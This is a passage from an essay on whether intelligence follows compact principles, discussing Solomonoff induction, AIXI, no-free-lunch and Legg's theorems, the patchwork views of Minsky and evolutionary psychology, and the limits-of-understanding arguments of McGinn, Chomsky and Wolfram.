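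No computer, however fast, can carry out the method. To find the weights, it would have to determine which programs print the observed string. Some programs run for a long time before they print anything and others run forever without printing anything, and Turing proved that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why this is unavoidable. Suppose that some computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable, because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So any method that can learn every computable sequence must be incomputable.

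Programmers can still build approximations by limiting how long each program may run. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction is possible if computers can feasibly estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity.

### Whether simplicity does the work

A program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "print 01 five times, then 1 forever", the 20-bit program might shrink to 5 bits and become the preferred program. Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that any language can imitate another using a fixed interpreter program, so lengths differ by at most a constant, which enough data will outweigh. Sterkenburg objects that for any given sequence the constant can be as large as you like.

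Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a conflict between the two standard defences of the method. Defenders answer objections to the choice of language by saying that the different versions converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that the method is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations don't always converge, so the first defence fails for the versions that anyone could run.

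Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the method's success. The proof above works for any weights, as long as every predictor in the pool has a positive weight. Favouring short programs affects how quickly the mixture learns a pattern, but not whether it eventually learns it. This weakens the claim that the questions about simplicity are solved. Mathematicians have defined "simple" exactly, relative to a language, but philosophers still dispute why anyone should expect simple hypotheses to be true.

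In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a new answer, which is to measure length relative to all the information a learner can already reach. Someone who has never come across *Hamlet* needs the full text to reproduce it, while someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. They prove that no predictor can do much better than this version of Solomonoff induction unless its code contains extra information about the data. Since no realistic alternative would be much more accurate, there is good reason to use the method if one could, though its predictions may still be inaccurate.

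### From prediction to action

An intelligent system also has to act. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory in a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward over all computable environments when simpler environments count for more, though other agents may do better in particular environments.

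An unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI perform badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out convinced that any departure from a certain routine will bring it zero reward forever. If the routine is tolerable, the agent has no reason to risk a departure and never finds out that it was wrong. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

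Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for building a combustion engine, and they concede that it has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and objects to idealized theories of this kind. But as a description of an ideal reasoner, AIXI supports the continuity view, because it is short and consists of old ideas about evidence, simplicity and reward, stated exactly.

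### No free lunch

Solomonoff induction would be useless in a world without patterns, and so would every other method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem shows that every learner classifies exactly 50% of unseen items correctly, no better than tossing a coin, when its accuracy is averaged over every possible way of sorting the items into two classes.

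Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that anyone can check by counting. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would answer 0. But each of the 16 numbers not yet seen could go to any of 19 values, so 19^16 rules fit the data, or about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them is

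f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with arithmetic that wraps round from 18 to 0, like a clock. It agrees with all three observations and turns 0 into 9. If every rule is equally likely, the observations reveal nothing about 0.

Experience alone can't teach us which kinds of rule to expect, because learning from past problems what the next one will be like is also a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution. In a simple example, each creature is born with one rule, with every possible rule equally likely, and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's number. After three days every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11, but on the fourth day the survivors do no better than chance. Selection can favour good learners only if some rules are already more common than others in the starting population. In nature some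 probably were, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because nearly all of the possible worlds it averages over are noise. At most one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Rathmanner and Hutter call it absurd to treat all possibilities as equally likely in real life. After seeing only black ravens, nobody thinks the next one is as likely to be red as black.

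Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real data are different. They took tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Language models also gave higher probability to simple number sequences, even before training. They conclude that the world and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity. This idea underlies the mathematical bounds that one of them, Andrew Gordon Wilson, uses to argue that deep learning is less mysterious than it seems.

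These experiments are good evidence about the data sets people care about, but they can't justify induction without already assuming it, because expecting the bias to help tomorrow is itself an induction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that modern networks' bias towards simplicity is a substantive assumption about which models are good, not a general rule of method. A general principle of intelligence would therefore have to be partly a claim about the world. It could still be as short as "the world is compressible", and it would hardly surprise readers of David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past.

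### Legg's theorem

No program can be a perfect predictor, and a short program can't even learn all the reasonably simple sequences. Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. A sequence counts as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. The result holds even if the program has unlimited time, memory and data.

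The proof uses the same trick as Putnam's argument:

1. Take any predictor, and write a second program that asks it for the next symbol, prints the opposite, and repeats this forever.
2. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
3. The second program is just the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
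4. If the predictor can learn everything up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, and so the predictor must have at least about n bits as well.

A program that could learn every pattern of up to a million bits would thus need to be about a million bits long.

Legg then shows that beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a predictor has this much power. Suppose mathematicians could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits. Someone could then write a program that checks all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one of this kind, and prints the predictor it is about. This program would be short, because it needs only the rules of proof, which have a fixed length, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. But it would be a short description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has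 no short description, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of proof system and programming language, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The theorem rules out a short, computable master algorithm that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity. It still allows a short theory of ideal prediction, such as Solomonoff induction, and it allows simple programs to learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated the beginning. People are intelligent even though they, too, presumably fail on some fairly simple sequences.

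Another result in the same paper limits the theorem's relevance much further. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n symbols some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. The sequences it fails to learn are practically impossible to compute, so nobody is likely to meet one. The predictor is very slow because it tries every program up to a certain length. After 100 symbols, it would need about 10^60 steps to predict the next one.

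In practice, then, the hard part of prediction is doing it quickly. Legg's argument still applies if complexity includes running time, so any fast predictor will fail on some sequence that is nearly as quick to generate. A system that has to answer within a second can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so it needs a way to choose which ones. Neither Solomonoff's theory nor Legg's theorem settles whether a few principles could guide that choice or it takes a long list of facts about the world.

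## The case that there are no compact principles

According to the patchwork view, quick, practical intelligence requires many special methods and particular facts, with no short theory behind them. If this is right, intelligence has no deep principles that could be counterintuitive, though their absence might itself surprise people.

### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist who helped McCarthy draft the Dartmouth proposal, gave the view its best-known slogan. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick". He is impressed by how reliable people are, since most of us go a lifetime without sticking a fork in an eye or leaving a room by the window.

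Minsky attributes human intelligence to variety. People know many ways to reach each kind of goal, so when one fails they try another. They can look at a problem from a different angle or borrow a method invented centuries ago. Their methods needn't be perfect, because they also remember how each one fails. Very few decisions depend on a single mechanism, and most come from conflicts and negotiations among many small processes. *Examining the Society of Mind* notes that Minsky does not look for a universal method of inference or a unifying mathematical theory to explain all this.

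The slogan makes Minsky sound more hostile to general principles than he needs to be. A system with many imperfect methods and a way to switch between them will usually be more reliable than a system with only one. This principle is short and applies to many kinds of system. Engineers rely on it when they give an airliner several separate hydraulic circuits. But it doesn't supply the methods themselves, which on Minsky's account make up most of a mind.

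### Specialized adaptations

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* that natural selection would make the mind a patchwork of specialized parts. Selection improves whatever solves the problems an animal's ancestors kept meeting, and a tool for one job usually beats a tool for several. This is why we own both corkscrews and cups, and why our bodies have both a heart and a liver. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect the mind to contain separate circuits for choosing food, choosing a mate, avoiding snakes and learning a language. They agree with the nineteenth-century psychologist William James that people behave more flexibly than other animals because people have more instincts.

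Cosmides and Tooby also doubt that a general-purpose mind could work. It would need a general measure of success, but what makes a good lunch has little in common with what makes a good brother. It would also have too many possibilities to consider, since ten options at every step give ten billion different plans of ten steps. And some useful facts are impossible to learn from experience. Many plants contain toxins that an adult's liver can handle but that may harm an embryo. No woman could work out which foods to avoid by observing her own pregnancies, because early miscarriages often go unnoticed and have many causes. Natural selection acts on the results of millions of pregnancies, and Cosmides and Tooby think it produced the nausea of early pregnancy because it protects the embryo.

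The toxin example is the best of these because it identifies knowledge that a learner would have to be born with. The argument that a learner would be overwhelmed by possibilities is weaker. It shows, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, that a learner must prefer some possibilities to others, but a preference for simple hypotheses would apply to every subject without needing a separate circuit for each.

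Cosmides and Tooby thought that children could never learn a language without built-in knowledge of what grammars are like, because infinitely many grammars fit the sentences a child hears. Large language models are a problem for this argument because they write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, although nobody programmed a grammar into them. But they train on far more words than any child hears, so they don't show that children could manage without built-in knowledge.

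Cosmides and Tooby's evidence about people comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Suppose an astrologer says that if a person is a Leo, then that person is brave. A sceptic should investigate Leos, who might be cowards, and cowards, who might be Leos. Brave people are irrelevant, because the astrologer never said that only Leos are brave. Fewer than 10% of people see this without help. If the rule is instead that anyone who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on their face, the people to check are those eating cassava and those without tattoos. The logic is the same, but 70 to 90% of people get this version right, even though they have never heard of such a custom. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have evolved circuits for catching cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

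However, the two versions also differ in that the sceptic wants to know whether the astrologer's rule is true, while the person checking tattoos takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it. Cosmides and Tooby report that further experiments ruled out a general logic of permissions as the explanation. Even if they are right about cheats, the result concerns only one kind of reasoning, and some people solve the astrologer puzzle.

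Cosmides and Tooby call their own view, that the mind is full of specialized circuits, "deeply at war with our intuitions", and compare it to another counterintuitive idea, that electrons have indeterminate positions. They argue that when a circuit works well, we don't notice how difficult its task is, an effect they call instinct blindness. Seeing feels so effortless that, according to a legend they repeat, Minsky once gave machine vision to a graduate student as a summer project. So the patchwork view can be as counterintuitive as the revision view, although it replaces common sense with a long catalogue of circuits rather than a law.

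### Whether people are general at all

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar dispute. LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he called brains "extremely general" because in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

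LeCun and three colleagues answered in a longer paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better. In their view, Carlsen is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. They add that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

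That last point is true of every learner, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, so we learn little from it about people in particular. Chess is a better example, since it has plenty of structure that people miss. But limited abilities can still have a general explanation. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves favour one broad way of building specialists, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data and then uses its model of the world to plan. If that worked for many kinds of specialist, a short explanation of why would be a general principle of intelligence.

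### Yudkowsky's early paper

Yudkowsky now defends the continuity view, but he once criticized the hope for a simple theory. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain everything. Quantum electrodynamics governs every atom in a bicycle, but knowing it isn't enough to build one.

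Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs, which depend on one another, unlike the tools in a Swiss army knife, where the corkscrew works without the scissors. The heart isn't specialized for running down prey, but a person can't hunt without one. Yudkowsky thought that physics envy also made researchers wasteful. In his account, they treated EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could modify its own rules of thumb, as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have reused its parts.

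Some of this has aged badly, since neural networks now hold conversations and write software. Yudkowsky listed them among the methods that were popular because they needed no store of built-in complexity, and insisted that such stand-alone algorithms were no substitute for intelligence. But he never held a pure patchwork view, since a complex set of principles might fill a textbook and still be much shorter than a description of a brain. His position is also consistent with his later enthusiasm for Solomonoff induction, which sets a standard for reasoning without specifying how to build a mind.

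### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Both concepts are useful. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected success at leaving descendants, and biologists can't calculate it from a few basic traits because it depends on nearly everything about the organism, its genes and its surroundings.

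Ngo thought intelligence was probably closer to fitness, because human and animal brains, human concepts, and neural networks are all messy. He did not count AIXI as a counterexample, for the same reason that he wouldn't count particle physics as a simple theory of biology. He conceded that people can handle many subjects they did not evolve to deal with, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a sign of deep principles. But animals can also thrive in places where they did not evolve, as rabbits did in Australia, and this doesn't make fitness easier to describe with an equation.

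He also asked how well common sense would predict the behavior of a much more intelligent being. We predict one another fairly well by assuming that people have consistent beliefs and goals. Extending that assumption to such a being might be like an engineer using Newton's laws where relativity would be slightly more accurate, or like a caveman using his feeling for thrown rocks to reason about outer space. Someone on the continuity view would expect the first, and someone on the revision view the second.

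Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, replied that he too thought intelligence was closer to fitness, but that this was no reason to give up on theory. Biologists who noticed how much different animals have in common would want to discover evolution, however messy fitness is. An equation that came up in the same discussion, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes the point well. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, then from one generation to the next

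change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and leave three offspring each, while the other half are pale and leave one each. Count dark as 1 and pale as 0. The average trait is 0.5, the average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the average trait rises by 0.25 and three-quarters of the next generation are dark. The same equation applies to wheat and bacteria. But the three and the one depend on birds, bark and weather, and the equation doesn't supply them.

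So fitness is a better example of a compact, general theory that leaves out most of the details than of something with no compact theory. Another participant objected that such theories have limited practical use. Engineers can build a search engine by combining many precise ideas, but a rough theory supports only conclusions close to it, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. On this view, someone who wants to know how an antidepressant works would learn more from studying animals that take antidepressants than from the theory of fitness.

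Ngo then separated two claims that he had previously treated as one. The first is that the best description of how intelligence works will be lawlike. The second is that intelligence has a well-defined limit, "perfect rationality", which theorists can study directly. Fitness shows that the first kind of claim can be true without the second. Biologists have good laws about fitness, but the idea of a perfectly fit organism makes no sense, since it is unclear whether it would live forever or have infinitely many children. Einstein learned a lot by imagining what happens near the speed of light, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining perfect fitness. He expected researchers to learn more from existing intelligent systems.

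Demski partly agreed about the limit, but he pointed out that some theorists start with an ideal reasoner so that they can work out what changes when its computing power is limited. Still, Ngo's doubt has some support, because Solomonoff induction and AIXI depend on a choice of programming language or starting weights.

### Simple theories of complicated things

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made the most direct case against the patchwork view. She argued that a particular mind is complicated because of its hardware, goals, surroundings and the accidents of its history, which a theory of all possible minds could leave out. Similarly, nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets can explain which kinds of coastline are possible and which are likely. The complexity comes from singling out one continent among all those that might exist.

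Kosoy went further and argued that there must be a simple theory of rationality, since people use rationality to decide which theory of physics to believe, and it is in that sense more basic than physics. Ngo was not persuaded. People can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game, and the ability to find simple laws might likewise be complicated.

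Another of Kosoy's critics pointed to algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For square matrices with n rows, the textbook method takes about n³ steps, a more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. For a thousand rows, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a billion steps and the second method takes about 250 million. Algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, so even if there is a simple algorithm for intelligence, the good ones might be enormously long.

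Kosoy replied that mathematicians could have a short theory whether or not there is a simple best method. If methods instead become more complicated without end as they get faster, a short proof might show that they do. This is a fair answer to the claim that there is no compact theory, but it leaves open that there may be no compact design. A 2002 result of Hutter's, which Salamon and colleagues describe, makes the distinction between theory and design a little less clear. A single short algorithm can search for a fast program for any well-defined class of problems and then run it, taking at most about five times the best running time that anyone could prove, plus a fixed delay. The delay is far too long for the algorithm to be practical.

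Ngo has since become more hopeful about theory. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he said he hoped for a more precise theory of intelligence and used energy as a comparison. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes his view that "the principles of agency are scale-free", so that we can learn about AI from economics and politics. He has also sketched, though not yet developed into a theory, a way of thinking of a mind as a coalition of smaller agents that trade, vote and bargain, and he credits Minsky with the basic idea. If this works, the parts of a mind could be as varied as Minsky thought, and the compact principles would describe how those parts settle their conflicts.

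### Evidence from animals

In their 2010 paper, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár looked for evidence on whether intelligence follows from simple principles or is a patchwork of separate tricks. They reasoned that if it follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a cleverer animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers make a faster parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If it is a patchwork, each improvement needs a new trick, and no simple mutation should help much.

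In some studies, brain size correlated with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. This is only weak evidence for simple principles, because a larger brain also has room for more special tricks. Other things besides size clearly matter too. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and crows solve difficult problems with brains smaller than a walnut.

Salamon and colleagues also argued that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so it seems that evolution can get from a flatworm to a clever animal fairly easily. This is better evidence than brain size, because these brains are built very differently. For instance, most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. But the lineages were not wholly independent,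 because they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor that could probably already learn in simple ways. Evolving neurons may have been the hard part. Salamon and colleagues mention an argument that this might have taken a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most planets with life. We would not notice how unlikely it was, because observers could only exist on a planet where it happened.

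Other evidence points both ways. People find their way home easily but struggle with long sums in their heads, which suggests that evolution produces particular skills more readily than general ones. Human societies became more capable through both broad inventions, such as the scientific method, and particular ones, such as potato farming. AI researchers had made progress with general tools for reasoning about probability and with special tricks such as Google's method for ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured simple principles and called it "extremely preliminary", which seems about right.

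### How the forecasts turned out

The same paper contains forecasts about AI, and these are easier to check than the biology. Salamon and colleagues expected different things depending on which view was correct:

| | If there are simple principles | If intelligence is a patchwork | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or special tricks added one by one | General training methods with much more hardware and data |
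| Warning | Very little | Gradual progress | Fast progress, but visible for years |
| Inner workings | Perhaps clear enough to prove a system safe | A black box | Mostly a black box |
| Use of the brain | Researchers see why it works | Researchers copy its shortcuts | Loose inspiration |

The evidence only partly fits the patchwork view. Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe by inspecting its design, and hardware has mattered enormously, as that view predicted. But it also led people to expect a separate technique for each subject, whereas much the same training procedure produces networks that translate, write programs and describe photographs. Salamon and colleagues treated the simplicity of intelligence as one quantity, but a short training procedure can produce an enormously complicated network. They also forecast that if the principles were simple, AI might improve quite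 suddenly once it passed the human level, and this is still untested.

Scaling up training is also a cleaner version of the brain-size test. Researchers can enlarge a network without changing its basic design, which biologists can't do with a species, and larger networks trained on more data have generally performed better. This is good evidence that researchers don't have to invent a new trick for each new ability. But it doesn't show whether the larger network has learned something more general or has just learned more special tricks of its own.

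## The case that the principles may be beyond human understanding

People have to understand what a large network has learned to tell whether it is something general or only more tricks. On the limits view, they may never be able to. Some defenders of this view think human minds lack the necessary concepts, while others think some processes are too complicated for any mind to summarize.

### McGinn on closed minds

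The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the first idea its standard form in 1989, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, though electrons exist all the same. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness:

1. Some property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
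2. Introspection can't reveal this property, because people who look inward find experiences and never neurons.
3. Studying the brain from outside can't reveal it either. Observers find cells and signals arranged in space, and the concepts they invent to explain those observations describe more things of the same kind.
4. People have no other way to find it.

McGinn thought that the missing property was perfectly natural, and that a differently built mind might find it obvious.

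The third step is questionable, since physicists have explained what they saw by inventing fields and quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has ever seen. Even if the argument works for consciousness, it doesn't carry over to intelligence, because it depends on a gap between what we know from the inside and what we can observe from the outside. A researcher who wants to know why a network recognizes cats can observe both the behaviour and the mechanism from the outside.

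McGinn later suggested, in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), that people understand things by breaking them into parts and following the rules by which the parts combine. This works well for geometry and grammar, but he thought it failed for consciousness and free will. A neural network consists entirely of simple units that combine according to known rules, so on McGinn's account it is the kind of thing people can understand, except that it has billions of parts.

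### Chomsky on problems and mysteries

The linguist Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He thinks it is a truism that there are mysteries. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason to expect mental capacities to be free of similar limits. Rats can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they have no concept of a prime. A mystery for one species may be instinctive for another, as with ants and bees, which navigate by instinct in ways that people can't without instruments.

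Chomsky adds that we should be grateful for these limits, because a creature with no built-in constraints would have no abilities. The no-free-lunch theorem supports his point, since every learner needs a bias, and a bias that helps it learn some patterns will hinder it with others.

This makes it likely that people can't understand some things, but not that intelligence is one of them. Chomsky's candidate is ordinary choice, especially the choice of what to say. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he observes that scientists have learned a lot about how a person reaches for a cup, but nobody even asks why the person carries out that plan rather than another. Descartes had noticed that people constantly say new things that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them. Chomsky suggests that we can grasp determinism and randomness, but free action may fit neither.

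Language models have weakened this example because they also produce new sentences that suit the circumstances, and they choose each word by a fixed calculation followed by a random draw. People may well choose their words in some other way, but Descartes was wrong to think that no machine could use language like this.

### Newton's absurd idea

Chomsky's best evidence comes from the history of physics. Galileo, Descartes and their followers held the mechanical philosophy, the view that the world is a machine whose parts move one another by contact, like the gears of a clock. They considered a theory intelligible only if a skilled artisan could in principle build a device that worked in the way it described, and Galileo rejected the traditional theories of the tides because nobody could build such a device for them. They wanted to get rid of explanations that relied on hidden sympathies between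 things, or on a stone's wish to return to its natural place.

In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law of gravity that had no mechanism in it. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree is. Its acceleration towards the Earth is therefore 60², or 3,600, times smaller, and it falls about as far in a minute as the apple does in a second. The numbers come out right, but nothing in the theory connects the Earth to the Moon.

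The leading physicists of the time were appalled by Newton's principle of attraction. Christiaan Huygens called it an absurdity, and Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the hidden sympathies. Newton largely agreed. In a letter of 1693 he called action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe in it. He spent the rest of his life looking for something that might carry the force, perhaps a subtle spirit hidden in all bodies, and never found it. He defended his law on the grounds that it accounted for the motions of the planets and the sea, whatever the cause of gravity.

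According to the historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Chomsky quotes, Newton's physics took 40 years to displace Descartes's even in British universities. In the nineteenth century another historian, Friedrich Lange, wrote that people had become so used to forces that they no longer saw any difficulty in one body acting on another through empty space. Nobody had explained how this was possible, but scientists no longer required an explanation.

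Chomsky concludes that scientists lowered their goal from making the world intelligible to making intelligible theories. Anyone who learns Newton's equation can use it to predict an eclipse but still can't say how the Sun pulls on the Earth. By 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell regarded the old worry about this as little more than prejudice. He wrote that a world of billiard balls would seem intelligible only because it would never surprise us enough to show that we didn't understand it.

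Chomsky's account casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that intuitions can adapt to a strange theory, because it implies that Lange's contemporaries, who found gravity natural, had only got used to it. But a general principle of intelligence would only have to be an intelligible theory. If a law predicted any learner's performance as reliably as Newton's law predicts eclipses, most researchers would accept it without a picture of why it holds.

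### Einstein's answer and Dennett's

Physicists eventually dealt with the feature that Newton found absurd. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter bends the space and time around it. Changes in the bending travel at the speed of light, and a planet responds only to the bending where it is. Astronomers confirmed the speed in 2017, when detectors picked up gravitational waves from two neutron stars that had collided about 130 million light years away, and a satellite recorded gamma rays from the same collision less than two seconds later. In Chomsky's terms, Newton's question was a problem and not a mystery, although physicists took more than two centuries to solve it.

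Einstein's theory resolved Newton's complaint that one body could affect another with nothing in between. Chomsky could correctly reply that no artisan can build a bent space-time either, and that the mechanical philosophy never came back. But later physicists still explained what Newton, the best-qualified person alive, had found inconceivable. Finding something inconceivable is therefore poor evidence that nobody will ever understand it, and the vitalists had made a similar mistake about life.

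Dennett objects to McGinn and Chomsky that people, unlike monkeys, have language. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it is never baffled, whereas people can ask the questions they supposedly can't answer. Chomsky himself taught that a speaker can understand endlessly many new sentences, and Dennett sees no reason why the sentences of a correct theory of the mind shouldn't be among them. People also think with tools and in groups. A person with a pencil can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, and a team of scientists can understand an experiment that no single member understands completely.

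Chomsky answers the point about endless sentences in responding to a similar argument by the physicist David Deutsch. English contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. Likewise, a mind could keep finding new explanations forever and never reach the one it needs. A person can also read every sentence of a quantum field theory textbook without understanding the subject. Dennett is right that the comparison with monkeys is weak, but not all of his examples of tools support his argument. Someone who multiplies two numbers with a pencil gets the product but gains no insight into why the digits come out as they do.

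### Processes with no shortcut

The billionth decimal digit of 1/7 is 8. We can work this out without a billion steps of long division because the digits 142857 repeat forever, and the billionth digit is the fourth in that cycle. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them or do an equal amount of work. He calls this computational irreducibility.

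Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that a computer repeatedly updates, all at once, by a fixed rule. In the one he named Rule 30, every cell is either 1 or 0. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. If the first row is a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the next four rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, each one cell wider on both sides.

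The cell in the middle goes through the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, with no visible pattern. Wolfram's company used the rule for years to generate random numbers. The obvious way to find the millionth value is to compute a million rows. Wolfram believes no other method is much faster, though in 2019 he was still offering a prize for a proof.

He applied the idea to machine learning in a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* It describes experiments on systems much simpler than neural networks. In one of them, a computer searched for a cellular automaton whose pattern would die out after exactly 40 steps. The automaton had three colours, and its rule listed an outcome for each of 27 situations. The computer started with a blank rule and repeatedly changed one outcome at random, discarding any change that moved the lifetime further from 40.

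The search succeeded, but different runs found different rules, and none looked like something an engineer would design. In a similar experiment, each cell could follow either of two rules, and the pattern had to last 50 steps. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, using the second rule in just one well-chosen place, but the random search usually found a complicated solution instead. In another experiment, 50,000 random changes produced a system that came close to computing a chosen mathematical function, and again he could not identify a mechanism.

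Wolfram thinks neural networks work the same way. In his view, training picks out, from an enormous supply of complicated computations, one that "just happens" to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He expects "pockets" where a simpler description is possible, but no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, and no traditional mathematical science of machine learning.

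### Simple laws about complicated processes

Rule 30 shows that a process can be irreducible in its details and still obey simple laws. Every row after the first begins with 11. The cell just outside the pattern's left edge has a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so it becomes 1. The pattern's first cell is already 1 and has a 0 on its left, so it stays 1. We therefore know how the trillionth row begins without computing the rows before it.

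Rule 30 also obeys a statistical law. Changing a cell's left-hand neighbour always changes the cell's next value, so four of the eight possible situations lead to a 1. If a coin toss sets each cell in the starting row, half the cells will be 1s on average at every later step. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

Wolfram's essay contains a candidate for a general principle. He says training succeeds because so many computations are available that a blind search can keep finding improvements without getting stuck. This is a short claim about many different systems. His pessimism is mostly about what systems have learned, though, and this claim is about the learning process.

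Wolfram's experiments are also very different from recognizing cats. When the goal is a pattern that lasts 40 steps, there are no new cases to generalize to, so any rule that works is as good as any other. He did look at generalization in the system that computed a function, by running it on every possible input, including kinds it wasn't trained on. The most common result was a meaningless blank row, but the next most common were two values that the function takes. Most of those inputs didn't represent any number, though, so they had no right answer. New photographs do have right answers, so a network that recognizes cats in them must have learned some regularity in photographs, and that regularity might be possible to describe. Finally, irreducibility isn't specific to humans, because even a much more intelligent being would have to run a process that has no shortcut.

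### Teaching grandmasters what a machine found

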